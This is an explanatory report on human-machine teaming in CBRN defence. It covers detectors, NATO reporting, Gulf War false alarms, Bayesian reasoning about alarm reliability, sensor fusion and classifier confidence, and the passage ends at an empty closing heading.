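# Human-machine teaming in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence: detection, decision support and operator roles

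## What CBRN defence involves and what the chemical officer does

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) defence means limiting the harm that toxic chemicals, disease organisms, radioactive material and nuclear explosions do to people and military operations. Armies took it up during the First World War, after poison gas reached the battlefield in April 1915. It now covers accidents and natural disasters as well as attacks. In *DINO_AVE CBRN is a Form of Contact*, published in Army Chemical Review, Captain Kassi Gulliford argues that the CBRN hazard soldiers are most likely to meet is an industrial one, such as a chemical store broken open by enemy fire or a routine accident.

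*FM 3-11*, the U.S. Army's 2019 field manual on CBRN defence, divides the work into assessing hazards, protecting the force against them and mitigating their effects. NATO's CBRN defence concept (NATO, 2025) divides it into five parts: detection, identification and monitoring; knowledge management; physical protection; hazard management; and medical countermeasures and care. Sensors and software are used mostly in the first two.

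### What a sensor can measure

A chemical detector usually draws in air and measures a physical property of the molecules, such as which wavelengths of light they absorb. For vapour, it can report a match with a stored pattern in seconds to minutes, but a harmless substance can sometimes produce the same match. Liquids and fine droplets are harder to detect because they may give off little vapour for the instrument to draw in.

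Radiation meters respond almost at once because each ray or particle that strikes the detector produces its own signal. A simple meter shows the dose rate where the operator stands. A spectrometer also sorts the rays by energy, and a trained reader can identify the radioactive substance from the pattern. Radiological hazards come from a ruptured source or a damaged reactor, without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion is obvious without instruments, but crews use the same meters to measure its fallout, the radioactive dust that settles downwind over hours.

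Biological agents are slow to identify. An air sampler can count particles and detect that some glow under ultraviolet light, as living matter does, but pollen glows too. A laboratory usually has to grow the organism or read its genetic material to identify it, which can take hours or days. The earliest sign may be a rise in the number of sick soldiers, without any alarm, which is why NATO counts medical diagnosis and health surveillance as part of detection, especially for biological incidents. In *Developing CBRN Situational Understanding for Decision Support* (2026), Samuels, a research chemist with the U.S. Army, expects genetic sequencing of air and wastewater to reveal an outbreak well before doctors would recognise it from symptoms, but he reports no trial of the idea.

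### Point and standoff detectors

A point detector measures the air, surface or radiation where it stands. The oldest example is the canary, which coal miners carried underground because carbon monoxide killed the bird before it harmed them. Nino (2024), in *From canary to computer*, traces the practice from the mines to the trenches of the First World War and the Gulf War of the 1990s. Like every point detector, the canary responded only once the hazard had reached it. Armies therefore place detectors ahead of their troops. Samuels describes cheap microsensors that a force can scatter along routes and in areas it cannot see.

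A standoff detector finds a cloud or source from a distance. One type, the hyperspectral camera, splits the light from each point of a scene into many narrow bands, and software can identify a gas by comparing the result with a library of known chemicals. Another type, lidar, sends out laser pulses and measures how much light comes back from particles in the air. Lidar shows where a cloud is and how dense it is, including clouds of droplets or dust that the camera would miss, but it does not identify the material.

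Two examples from Samuels show that these instruments need information from other sources. In a 2018 test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, a hyperspectral camera detected a harmless stand-in chemical after airbursts 2.5 and 5.1 kilometres away. Such a camera can identify a gas almost instantly, but only if it sees the initial release, and in the test a radar pointed it to where the shells would arrive. Using one sensor's reading to point or launch another is called cueing. The second example is a lidar scan showing two plumes, one from a vehicle spraying a biological simulant and the other from a burning tyre. The simulant plume was broader and denser, but telling which plume is dangerous requires other evidence.

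### Operator, chemical officer, commander

The detector operator runs the instrument and reports what it shows. The chemical officer, whom many armies now call the CBRN officer, works out what the reading means for the unit and advises the commander. The commander decides what to do and accepts the risk.

The operator is often not a specialist. American companies form CBRN teams from soldiers who have other jobs. In Army Chemical Review's *The Lasting Effects and Dangers of Not Training on CBR Threats*, Major Karl Jahrsdoerfer writes that the specialists in a typical manoeuvre unit are one second lieutenant and, in some cases, a staff sergeant. In 2025 the Army stopped requiring commanders to hold annual chemical training, which some officials justified by pointing to better masks and detectors. Jahrsdoerfer replies that soldiers without regular practice will be slower to put on their masks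 and will doubt their equipment. He gives no measurements, and the size of the loss is unknown. Gulliford argues that a unit can relearn how to run a detector in the weeks before it deploys, but cannot get used to working in gloves and a protective suit in that time.

Chemical officers serve on staffs from battalion upwards. Much of their work comes before any incident. Major Derek E. Taylor describes CBRN staffs assessing the threat, writing the defence plan and modelling possible incidents while the wider operation is still being planned. During operations they run the warning and reporting system, model hazards and advise on where to send reconnaissance and decontamination units. The division is the lowest level with enough people to do this round the clock. Under U.S. Army doctrine, chemical officers are expected to turn technical information into something a commander can use to make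 decisions about risk. A concentration reading is of little use to a commander, who needs to know, for example, whether troops can cross a bridge at dawn and what protective clothing they will need.

### The numbered reports

NATO members use a common series of numbered messages to pass on information about an incident. The rules come from a NATO operators' manual, ATP-45. An early edition, NATO's *Reporting Nuclear Detonations, Biological and Chemical Attacks* (2005), set out how land, air and naval forces report attacks and other releases, and how they predict and warn of the areas at risk. A restricted edition replaced NATO's *Warning and Reporting and Hazard Prediction* (2014) in March 2020, so the public account has to come from American doctrine. The U.S. Army Maneuver Support Center of Excellence's *Doctrine Update* (2024) lists a technical manual that has carried a later version of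 the NATO procedures since 2022. It also lists *FM 3-11*, the source for the routing below, as under revision.

| Report | What it carries | Who prepares it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN 1 | The observer's initial report | The unit that saw or detected the incident | Up through headquarters to the division's CBRN control centre; higher on request |
| CBRN 2 | Evaluated data | The headquarters controlling that unit | Neighbouring units and the division control centre |
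| CBRN 3 | Warning of the area where contamination is expected | Mainly the division control centre | Every unit that the hazard may affect |
| CBRN 4 | Results of reconnaissance, monitoring and survey | The units that take the measurements | The division control centre |
| CBRN 5 | Areas of actual contamination | The control centre | Subordinate commands, corps and theatre |
| CBRN 6 | Detailed information on the incident | Whoever has it, as the need arises | As required |

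People reading a map most need to distinguish a CBRN 3 from a CBRN 5. A CBRN 3 shows a prediction, which commanders must act on before survey teams have measured the ground. The teams' findings appear in a CBRN 5.

### One incident from alarm to stand-down

In a hypothetical case, a division is defending a river line. Before dawn, shells land around a freight yard two kilometres upwind of a maintenance company. Several minutes later, a point detector on the company's perimeter sounds an alarm for chemical vapour.

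Detection requires no decision from anyone because the soldiers follow a drill. The operator, a mechanic on additional duty, masks and shouts the warning, and everyone in earshot masks too. The company commander accounts for the soldiers and keeps them under cover. The operator then records the time, the reading, the wind and the direction of the shellfire.

To identify the chemical, the operator first reads its probable type from the detector's display, then repeats the measurement, with a second instrument if there is one. At brigade headquarters, the chemical officer tries to work out whether the shells carried a chemical agent or ordinary explosive ruptured a tank wagon in the yard. The officer checks the list of industrial sites from the planning stage and asks the intelligence staff what the enemy has been firing. The brigade commander needs to hear both explanations and which one the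 officer thinks is more likely.

Meanwhile, the company sends its CBRN 1 report. The brigade's chemical officer compares it with what other units have seen, fills in the gaps and issues a CBRN 2 report to neighbouring units and division.

Chemical officers at the division control centre predict the hazard area by combining the place and time of the release with the weather and the terrain. Software does most of the calculation and draws the area on a map. The officers have to judge whether its inputs are sound, above all the assumed quantity and the wind. The operator on the perimeter continues to take readings, which are among the few facts the officers can use to check the plot.

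The warning goes out as a CBRN 3 report. A battalion or brigade can prepare one itself but may lack the time. Some commanders order their units to move without showing them the plot.

The next decision is protective posture, the level of mask, suit and gloves that a unit must wear. American forces call it mission-oriented protective posture, or MOPP, and number the levels from zero, when the gear is within reach, to four, when suit, overboots, mask and gloves are all on. Gloves make it hard to program a radio, and the suit traps heat. According to the U.S. Army manual, units at MOPP 4 also march more slowly, burn more fuel and find it harder to coordinate movement with fire support. The chemical officer therefore recommends the lowest level that the hazard allows. The commander sets the level, perhaps accepting some risk on the far side of the river so that a counterattack can go ahead, and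 operators watch their detectors for any change that would alter the advice.

A survey replaces the prediction with measurements. The chemical officer proposes which roads and crossing points to check, and the commander decides which of them matter enough to risk a reconnaissance platoon. The platoon's operators take readings along each route, mark the edges of the contamination and send CBRN 4 reports. The control centre uses these reports to draw up the CBRN 5.

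Some decisions need stronger evidence than a field reading, so a specialist team collects samples of air, soil or liquid, records where each came from and escorts them to a laboratory. The *Doctrine Update* describes four levels of identification for such samples, and higher confidence allows decisions at a higher level. A field result is enough to keep a company in masks, but a government will want a laboratory result before it accuses its enemy of using a chemical weapon. The chemical officer tells the commander which level of identification the evidence has reached.

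The affected unit does the first decontamination itself. Gulliford stresses that quick, partial decontamination, which gets vehicles and crews back into the fight, is a company-level task done under the battalion's control and with the battalion's washing equipment. The chemical officer picks possible sites and trains the operators beforehand, and the commander decides when to pull vehicles out of the line. Chemical units take on larger jobs, but the CBRN platoons in American brigade combat teams do reconnaissance and have no decontamination equipment. Washing leaves contaminated ground, which the unit reports in another CBRN 4.

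Lowering the protective posture also requires an order. Operators check the air, the equipment and the ground. The chemical officer weighs their readings against the survey and any laboratory results, then recommends a lower posture. The commander orders the change, usually while monitoring continues. These steps can overlap with earlier ones. A survey may start before the second warning goes out, and a wind shift can mean the prediction has to be redone.

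### What counts as teaming

In a human-machine team, people and machines share one task, and the output of each changes what the other does. Three related terms have different meanings, although they can all apply to the same equipment.

Automation means a machine does a set task that a person used to do. For example, the U.S. programme CBRN Support to Command and Control links sensors into a common network, and its software automatically issues hazard warnings and reports. Nino, writing in the Army's acquisition magazine, also credits it with reducing false alarms, but gives no figures.

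Decision support means a machine supplies an analysis and a person decides what to do about it. Samuels describes how the same programme supports decisions by estimating the likely source of a release and projecting the hazard downwind. A chemical officer uses the projection to form a recommendation.

Autonomy means that a machine chooses how to reach a goal that people have set. A drone is autonomous in this sense if it receives the position of a plume from a lidar, finds its own route there and brings back a sample, even though people decide whether to send it.

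Teaming requires information to pass both ways between the officer and the software. In the invented incident, the chemical officer used the predicted area to choose which roads to survey. If readings from those roads then go back into the model, the plot shifts, and the officer sends the platoon somewhere else, the officer and the software are working on one task. An officer who just forwards the first plot is using the software only for decision support.

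In this field, "AI" refers loosely to at least four kinds of software, which fail in different ways. Statistical classifiers match a sensor's signal to a type of substance, but do badly on material unlike their training examples. Physical models fitted to data, such as those that estimate the point of release from sensor readings, can give wrong results if the wind data are inaccurate. Navigation software steers robots and drones, and its mistakes tend to be visible, such as when a vehicle stops in a doorway. Language models summarise reports or answer questions about doctrine, and their mistakes can be impossible to detect from the wording alone.

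## What a detector alarm does and does not show

When the detector on the river line sounded, the mechanic masked first and left others to work out the cause. That order makes sense because an alarm alone shows only that a signal inside the instrument has crossed a threshold the manufacturer chose. The likelihood of a real hazard depends on how well the detector distinguishes dangerous air from harmless air, and on how likely a hazard was before the alarm.

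### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

The hit rate is the share of real hazards for which a detector alarms. The false alarm rate is how often it alarms when no hazard is present, per test or per hour. A detector with a hit rate of 95% misses 5 hazards in 100. If its false alarm rate is 1% per hour, it gives a false alarm about once in 100 hours, or roughly every four days if it runs continuously.

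A detector's hit rate and false alarm rate both depend on the conditions in which it is used. Engineers measure the hit rate for a particular substance at a particular concentration, and the same detector is usually less likely to detect it at a lower concentration. A false alarm rate measured on a clean test range may not hold in a motor pool, where the air contains fuel and exhaust fumes.

The detector gives each air sample a score, such as how closely its signal matches a stored pattern, and sounds an alarm if the score passes a set threshold. Contaminated air usually scores higher than clean air, but scores fluctuate and some harmless vapours resemble dangerous ones, so the scores of harmless and hazardous samples overlap. Wherever the manufacturer sets the threshold within that overlap, the detector will miss some hazards and sound an alarm for some harmless samples.

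Suppose a detector's scores for clean and contaminated air follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold gives a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% per hour. Lowering the threshold until the detector catches 99% of hazards raises the false alarm rate to 5%. Raising it until false alarms fall to 0.1% cuts the hit rate to about 81%. Improving both rates at once requires a detector whose scores for clean and contaminated air overlap less.

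### How likely it is that an alarm is real

The base rate is how probable a hazard was before the alarm. Suppose a chemical hazard is present at a unit's position in 1 hour out of 10,000, and the unit runs a detector with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate. Over 10,000 hours, the detector will probably alarm in the one dangerous hour. It will also alarm in about 100 of the 9,999 safe hours, so only about 1 in 101 alarms will be real.

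Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the exact figure:

chance that an alarm is real = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With these numbers, that is 0.000095 ÷ (0.000095 + 0.009999), or about 0.9%.

Now suppose intelligence officers report chemical shells moving up to the enemy's guns, and the chemical officer judges the chance of a hazard in the next hour to be 1 in 20. With the same detector, the probability that an alarm is real becomes 0.0475 ÷ (0.0475 + 0.0095), or about 83%.

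| What changes | Hit rate | False alarm rate per hour | Base rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The detector never misses | 100% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% |
| False alarms fall tenfold | 95% | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% |
| A hazard is ten times as likely | 95% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Intelligence points to an attack | 95% | 1% | 1 in 20 | 83% |

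Even a perfect hit rate would hardly help, because almost all the alarms come from safe hours. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, but with the base rate still at 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer would have to cut the false alarm rate about 500-fold to give an alarm an 83% chance of being real. The detector would then give a false alarm about once in six years of continuous running. The officer's knowledge of the enemy, the wind and the freight yard upwind can therefore matter more than a better detector.

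This depends on the officer's estimate of the base rate being roughly right. Nobody keeps statistics on chemical attacks against a particular battalion, so the estimate is a judgement. An officer who assumes 1 in 20 when the true rate is 1 in 1,000 will treat an alarm as 83% likely to be real when the correct figure is about 9%. The estimate also has to come from something other than the alarm, or the officer counts the same evidence twice.

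Soldiers should still mask for an alarm that is 99% likely to be false, because masking takes seconds and breathing a nerve agent can kill. Even if the chance of a real attack is only 0.9%, masking is the right response as long as being caught unmasked in one is more than about 100 times as bad as masking for nothing. The probability matters more for later decisions that put greater strain on soldiers, such as whether to keep a battalion in full suits through a hot afternoon.

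The absence of an alarm is also evidence. If the base rate is 5%, an hour without an alarm lowers the chance that a hazard was present to about 0.3%. This applies only if the detector is working and can recognise the hazard.

### A hundred detectors

A large force runs many detectors at once, and their false alarms add up. If 100 detectors each have a false alarm rate of 1% per hour, a headquarters that receives all their signals will get about one false alarm an hour, or 24 a day. They may arrive in bunches, since the same smoke can drift over several detectors, but the average stays the same. The headquarters can respond to fewer false alarms if it compares readings from neighbouring detectors before it reacts, unless the same cause has set them all off.

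The numbers in service are much larger. Smiths Detection (2023), which makes the hand-held Joint Chemical Agent Detector (JCAD), reported delivering more than 91,000 of them to the U.S. Department of Defense over 16 years. If one in ten of those were running with the 1% false-alarm rate, together they would produce about 91 false alarms an hour. The 1% rate is an illustration, not a measured figure for the JCAD.

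This example is fairly generous. The U.S. Army's *Aerosol Vapor Chemical Agent Detector (AVCAD)* (2026), a notice in which the Army asks manufacturers what they could supply, calls for an average of at least 50 hours between false alarms. That allows a false alarm rate of up to 2% per hour, twice the rate in the example. A hundred detectors that only just met the standard would give an average of two false alarms an hour. At that rate, with the same 95% hit rate and a hazard present in 1 hour out of 10,000, about 0.5% of alarms would be real. If a hazard were present in 1 hour out of 20, 71% of alarms would be real.

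### The alarms of 1991

American forces had this problem on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was thought likely to use chemical weapons, and U.S. units took more than 12,000 M8A1 automatic alarms to the theatre, according to GulfLINK, the Pentagon's website for its investigations of Gulf War illnesses. A platoon set out the M8A1, a point detector for nerve agents, upwind and wired it to as many as five warning units, which all sounded together.

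It is unclear how often the alarms went off during the Gulf War. GulfLINK's 1997 interim information paper, *M8A1 Automatic Chemical Agent Alarm*, gives no count but reports that they sounded so often that some soldiers lost confidence in them or switched them off. Some of the soundings may have been operators testing the horn during daily maintenance. Experience also varied between units. In another Pentagon narrative on GulfLINK, a cavalry squadron commander recalled hearing only occasionally of a false alarm in the five weeks before the ground war, though he may not have been told about alarms that platoons resolved themselves.

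The designers made the M8A1 very sensitive to give unprotected troops as much warning as possible, and, according to GulfLINK, the government accepted more false alarms in return. Soldiers in the desert got far more of them than many had expected. Oily smoke, blowing sand and heat all set the alarms off. Batteries that normally lasted 72 hours ran down in 30 to 32, and a weak battery could trigger the same signal as a nerve agent. One unit complained that soldiers were putting on protective gear because of flat batteries and might take a real attack less seriously.

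To check an alarm, soldiers commonly used the M256 kit, a small manual chemical test. A reading took 10 to 15 minutes, according to a Marine Corps document on GulfLINK (1997). The American broadcaster PBS described the kit as much more reliable than the chemically sensitive paper that soldiers wore around their wrists and ankles, but some common substances could also cause false readings with the kit, so the manuals required a repeat test. A few units could also use a Fox, an armoured vehicle carrying a mass spectrometer, which identifies a chemical by the masses of its molecules and their fragments. The first alert from a Fox was provisional, and the crew had to verify it.

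Several Fox alerts were investigated at length. At an ammunition supply point in Kuwait, a Marine crew under Gunnery Sergeant George Grass got alerts for three different chemical agents within 100 metres of each other. Grass passed the printed tapes up the chain of command. DVIDS's *Suspected Chemical Incidents 'Unlikely,' Reports Conclude* recounts that a bomb disposal team inspected the site the next day and found nothing, and that clearance teams found no chemical weapons there after the war. Investigators attributed the alerts to battlefield pollution, a nearby orchard or a nearby factory, but could not determine which.

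In 1993, Army specialists examined tapes from a Fox with the 24th Infantry Division and concluded that the crew had not followed the proper steps for verifying an alert. They believed that all the detections were false but could not say so with absolute certainty, according to the Department of Defense's *Fox Alerts in the 24th Infantry Division, Final Report* (2000). More tapes surfaced in 1997, and after studying both sets, the specialists were more confident that all eight detections were false alarms (Department of Defense, 2000).

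Even a mass spectrometer can indicate the wrong chemical. In September 1991, after the Gulf War had ended, soldiers at Camp Monterey in Kuwait fell ill when they spilled a can of what testers had already assessed as a riot control agent. A Fox crew tested a sample as a precaution, and the vehicle's mass spectrometer alarmed for a possible nerve agent. The final investigation, reported by DVIDS, found that no chemical warfare agent had been at the site.

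Most wartime alarms left much less to examine. Investigators wanted soil or tissue samples, a record of who had handled them, witnesses and expert review, but years later they often had only a logbook entry or someone's memory. The Department of Defense's *Al Jaber Air Base, Final Report* (2001) states their rule that neither an alarm alone nor a single observation is certain evidence that an agent was present. The department's earlier *Al Jaber Air Base* (1997) called chemical incidents near that Kuwaiti base "unlikely", largely because nobody had found chemical munitions, stores or casualties anywhere in Kuwait.

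That argument relies on the base rate, and it is sound within limits. If no chemical weapons were in Kuwait, every alarm there was false, no matter how many sounded. But the argument is weaker for ruling out very low exposures, which might cause no casualties at the time. It also becomes circular if investigators dismiss each alarm because attacks were rare and then cite the lack of confirmed alarms as proof that attacks were rare.

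In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry and General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to veterans that no information indicated any use of chemical or biological weapons. The Los Angeles Times (1994) contrasted their letter with a Senate report in which veterans described ten rocket attacks that had released fumes or set off alarms. *Chemical warfare agent detectors probe the fogs of war*, an article in Chemical and Engineering News, asked whether the American detectors could have detected the very low concentrations of chemical agents that Senator Richard Shelby suspected had made veterans ill.

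Agreement between different detection methods is stronger evidence than a lone M8A1 alarm, though it does not show where a chemical came from or whether anyone used it as a weapon. PBS's *Detections of Chemical Weapons*, a chart compiled from American and Czech military documents, includes an American report of an unidentified nerve agent on 17 January 1991 and gives the methods as the M8A1, the M256 kit and a hand-held monitor. Two days later, a Czech chemical unit in the same part of Saudi Arabia reported the nerve agent sarin after wet-chemistry tests and work in a mobile laboratory.

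The Pentagon eventually accepted that U.S. forces might have exposed some of their own troops. In 1996, it announced that about 5,000 soldiers might have breathed mustard or sarin in March 1991, when Army engineers blew up an ammunition depot in southern Iraq, according to Discover's *The Unfinished War*. By 2000, the Pentagon's estimate had grown to 101,752. *Gulf War Illnesses* (2004), by GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, concluded that the evidence could not adequately support the Pentagon's conclusions about exposure. These findings do not establish what set off the alarms in January and February.

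### Tests of two later detectors

The JCAD, which units received in the years after the war, is much smaller than the M8A1 and responds to more types of agent. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees trials that show whether equipment works for its intended users. DOT&E's *Joint Chemical Agent Detector (JCAD)*, which covers tests up to 2006, reports that the device detected four chemical agents more than 90% of the time and a fifth 85% of the time. False alarms, for which DOT&E published no rates, were acceptably rare on land but unacceptably frequent aboard ship, and testers had not yet measured them in aircraft.

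The result means that a sailor has less reason than a soldier to believe an alarm, even when both use the same detector model with the same threshold. Raising the threshold for ships would have reduced the number of alarms, but the detector would also have missed hazards. The programme instead looked for other ways to detect agents at sea.

Unlike the JCAD, the AVCAD is meant to detect droplets and solid particles as well as vapour. DOT&E reported that in 2020 equipment from both competing manufacturers broke down so often during false alarm testing that the programme manager stopped the trial. In 2022, soldiers, sailors and marines tried the detectors on land and aboard ship. DOT&E's entry for that year, *Aerosol and Vapor Chemical Agent Detector (AVCAD)*, describes numerous false alarms, at a rate above the permitted level in some important environments. The test units also failed to distinguish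 cyberattacks on the detectors from simulated chemical attacks. The Air Force withdrew from the programme, partly because it doubted that the detector would meet its needs, and the Pentagon continued with only one manufacturer, Smiths Detection.

In its entry for 2023, DOT&E reported that the AVCAD could detect aerosols that the JCAD would miss, but that it detected agents at the required level in only 22% of test cases. Its false alarm rate was within the limit early in testing but exceeded it after a software change, and the office did not explain why. Software that decides what counts as a match can shift both rates at once, so a hit rate from before an update and a false alarm rate from after it do not describe the same detector. The AVCAD had gone through four changes of hardware or software, and testers had no full set of results for the last version.

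Individual AVCADs with identical hardware and software also performed very differently. A chemical officer who knew the fleet's average hit rate could still misjudge how well the detector on the perimeter would perform.

Smiths Detection then rewrote the detection software to find more agents with fewer false alarms. The Army and Marine Corps tested the new version in August 2024, and the Navy tested it at sea that October. DOT&E planned to give its verdict in a classified report in early 2025 and, according to its *Joint Biological Tactical Detection System (JBTDS)*, to issue a classified report on a biological detector in spring 2026. Publishing exact figures would show an enemy where a detector is weak, but without them outsiders can apply Bayes' rule only to the required false alarm rate, not to the rate the detector achieved.

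Less information about the AVCAD has been made public since then. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not mention the classified AVCAD report. It states that testers had not finished retesting the latest upgrades and that the office could not yet give an accurate evaluation. DOT&E had stopped overseeing the programme in July 2025, on the grounds that development had stabilised and no significant upgrades remained.

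The AVCAD's schedule has slipped as well. CPE CBRND, the Pentagon office that buys CBRN equipment, once expected approval for full-rate production in fiscal year 2025. DOT&E later gave the target as March 2026. In April 2026 the U.S. Army was asking industry for production-ready detectors and for prices on orders of 500 to 5,000 a year. It wanted at least 370 hours of use between serious failures, down from the original requirement of 850. The fiscal year 2026 budget request, as summarised by HigherGov, still gives fiscal year 2027 as the date when the first military units will be ready to use the AVCAD.

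## How readings from several sensors are combined

Better detectors arrive slowly, as the AVCAD's history shows, so armies and civil agencies also try to learn more from the detectors they already have. One way is sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of what is present and where. The mechanic on the river line would do a simple version of this by checking the alarm with a second instrument. How useful that check is depends mainly on whether both instruments can go wrong for the same reason.

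### Three levels of fusion

Software can combine sensor readings as raw signals, features or decisions. To combine raw signals, the software uses everything the instruments measure, such as two complete spectra recorded in the same second. To combine features, it first reduces each signal to a few useful measurements, such as the position and height of its peaks. To combine decisions, it takes each detector's result, such as "nerve agent" or "nothing found", and merges the results, for example by majority vote.

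Combining raw signals preserves the most information, including signs too faint to set off any single detector. It also requires the most bandwidth and software written for those particular instruments. Voting works with almost any mix of detectors, but it gives a detector that barely crossed its threshold the same weight as one with an unmistakable signal.

Commercial factors partly determine the stage of processing at which sensor data can be combined. EU-SENSE, a European Union research project that ended in 2021, built a small network of chemical detectors from several suppliers. Szklarski and Oleś (2021), in *Final Project Report*, explain that the team wanted to combine data before the instruments had fully processed them, because it expected full processing to discard useful information. But manufacturers use different data formats and encrypt most of their output. The team could access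 the less processed data largely because its main supplier was a partner in the project.

Taking a majority vote among sensors discards some of the information in their readings. A simulation in *An Evidence Hierarchy for Bayesian Object Classification via OSINT-Aided Heterogeneous Sensor Fusion* (Nausner and Hubner, 2026) gives an idea of how much this reduces accuracy. It modelled six sensors and four unnamed types of threat. In the first method, software identified the most likely threat from each sensor separately and took a majority vote. In the second, it scored how well each reading fitted every type of threat, then multiplied the scores for each type. The vote was right in 68% of 10,000 runs and the second method in 77%. In a simpler scenario with seven sensors, the figures were 79% and 95%. Adding sensors kept improving the second method but helped the vote much less.

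Cueing is different from fusion. In the 2018 trial at Dugway, the radar directed the hyperspectral camera, but the software identified the chemical from the camera's image alone. Cueing can still make an alarm more believable, because a detector that flies to a suspicious cloud samples air that is more likely to contain a hazard than air chosen at random.

Showing several sensors on one map does not fuse their readings, although officials often call it fusion. In 2015 American forces in South Korea tested Project JUPITR (Joint U.S. Forces Korea Portal and Integrated Threat Recognition), which put cameras, radars and chemical and biological detectors on a single screen. A Pentagon official quoted in AFCEA's *Arming Against Chem-Bio Attacks* described this as fusing the information so that a commander could decide with high confidence. According to the U.S. Army's *Army scientists improve biosurveillance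 technology* (2015), the screen was mainly a map with a symbol for each sensor, which showed when that sensor had detected something. The people watching had to judge for themselves how separate observations were related, such as two alarms and a suspicious truck.

### What a second alarm adds

The calculation is easiest with odds. The odds of a hazard are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is not. Each alarm multiplies the odds by the detector's likelihood ratio, which is its hit rate divided by its false alarm rate. For sensors whose errors are independent, Bayes' rule becomes:

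posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of sensor A × likelihood ratio of sensor B × …

Detector A, the detector from the earlier example, has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% per hour, so its likelihood ratio is 95. If a hazard is present in 1 hour out of 10,000, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, and an alarm raises them to 95 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.9%.

Now the unit adds detector B, which has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2% per hour. B is worse than A on both counts, and its likelihood ratio is only 45. But if B also alarms in the same hour, the odds rise to 4,275 to 9,999, a probability of about 30%, which is higher than any realistic improvement to detector A would have achieved.

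If B stays silent, the chance that A's alarm is real falls from 0.9% to 0.1%. B misses 10% of hazards and is silent in 98% of safe hours, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1.

If a unit reacts only when detectors A and B both alarm, it catches 85.5% of hazards, because either detector can miss one, and gets a false alarm about once in seven months of continuous running. If it reacts when either detector alarms, it catches 99.5% of hazards but gets a false alarm in about 3% of hours. A unit can use both rules, putting on masks when either detector alarms and waiting for the other before taking a more disruptive step.

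### When both detectors are wrong for the same reason

The multiplication works only if a false alarm from A does not make a false alarm from B more likely. This condition often fails because the detectors sample the same air. Suppose exhaust fumes or another shared cause sets off B in half of A's false alarms. Once A has alarmed, B is 90% likely to alarm if the hazard is real and 50% likely if it is not. B's likelihood ratio drops from 45 to 1.8, and the probability of a hazard after both alarms is only about 1.7%. An officer who assumed that the errors were independent would overestimate this probability almost 18-fold.

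| What the detectors do | Likelihood ratio of the added reading | Chance of a hazard if the base rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of a hazard if the base rate is 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alarms, with no other detector | None | 0.9% | 83% |
| A and B alarm, with independent errors | 45 | 30% | 99.6% |
| A and B alarm, and B shares half of A's false alarms | 1.8 | 1.7% | 90% |
| A and a copy of A alarm, and the copy shares 90% of A's false alarms | 1.06 | 1.0% | 84% |
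| A alarms and B stays silent, with independent errors | 0.10 | 0.1% | 34% |

Adding a second detector of the same type helps identify some false alarms but not others. Both instruments measure the same property of a molecule, so a harmless vapour that sets off one will also set off the other. In 1991, a second M8A1 detector would have exposed many of the false alarms caused by weak batteries, since two batteries rarely run down in the same hour, but oily smoke would have set off both detectors.

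Instruments based on different physical principles are less likely to make the same errors. The EU-SENSE detectors included ion mobility spectrometers, which time how fast charged molecules drift through a gas, and flame detectors, which burn the sample and measure the light that particular elements give off. A harmless vapour may drift at the same speed as a hazardous one, but it is less likely to contain the same element as well. Laboratories apply the same idea to biological samples. JUPITR's highest level of confirmation in Korea required at least two complementary techniques, such as one that copies a stretch of DNA and one that measures light from a chemical reaction.

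Sensors that work on different principles can still have related errors, because sensors in one box share a power supply, an air inlet and the weather. Nausner and Hubner's method treats the sensors' errors as independent, which they call a very strong assumption that needs checking against real data. Their simulation therefore cannot show how much of the gain from combining sensors would remain in conditions that affect them all, such as a dusty street.

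Detectors of the same type are useful when a force spreads them out. If alarms move across a line of detectors at the speed of the wind, an electrical fault is unlikely, and the officer can tell where the cloud is heading. Harmless smoke also moves with the wind, so a different type of detector is still needed to identify what the cloud contains.

### How a classifier turns a spectrum into a label

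Many detectors now use a trained classifier to name the substance. To train it, developers expose the instrument to known substances at known concentrations, record the spectra and label each one with the substance's name. A training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The developers then test the classifier on labelled spectra that they held back from training.

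The instrument records a spectrum as a list of numbers, such as how much light the air absorbs at each wavelength. The software subtracts the normal background and corrects for drift in the instrument. It then scores how well the remaining pattern fits each substance in its library and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The operator sees the substance with the highest percentage, and the display may label that percentage "confidence". The alarm sounds if this percentage and the estimated concentration are both high enough.

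Training helps most when gases have overlapping absorption patterns, which make them difficult to separate with older methods. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) describes models that separate such gases. In one case, a neural network improved methane detection in fluctuating conditions by correcting a distorted baseline, the level from which the instrument measures each peak.

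A classifier's confidence that a hazard is present depends on how common hazards were in its training set. If half the training spectra came from a hazardous substance, the classifier has in effect learned a base rate of 50%, and a confidence of 95% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. At a position where a hazard is present in 1 hour out of 10,000, the same reading means that the probability of a hazard is about 0.2%. A chemical officer who reads the 95% as the chance of an attack makes the same mistake as one who ignores the base rate when a simple alarm sounds.

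The percentages also depend on what the library contains. For example, a classifier whose library contains only substances X and Y might receive a spectrum that its model predicts in two of every thousand measurements of X and one of every ten thousand of Y. Neither fits well, but the percentages have to add up to 100, so the display shows X with 95% confidence. If the developers add a category for unfamiliar material, and the model predicts this spectrum in two of every hundred measurements of such material, the figure for X falls to 9%.

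### Simulants, new surroundings and unknown substances

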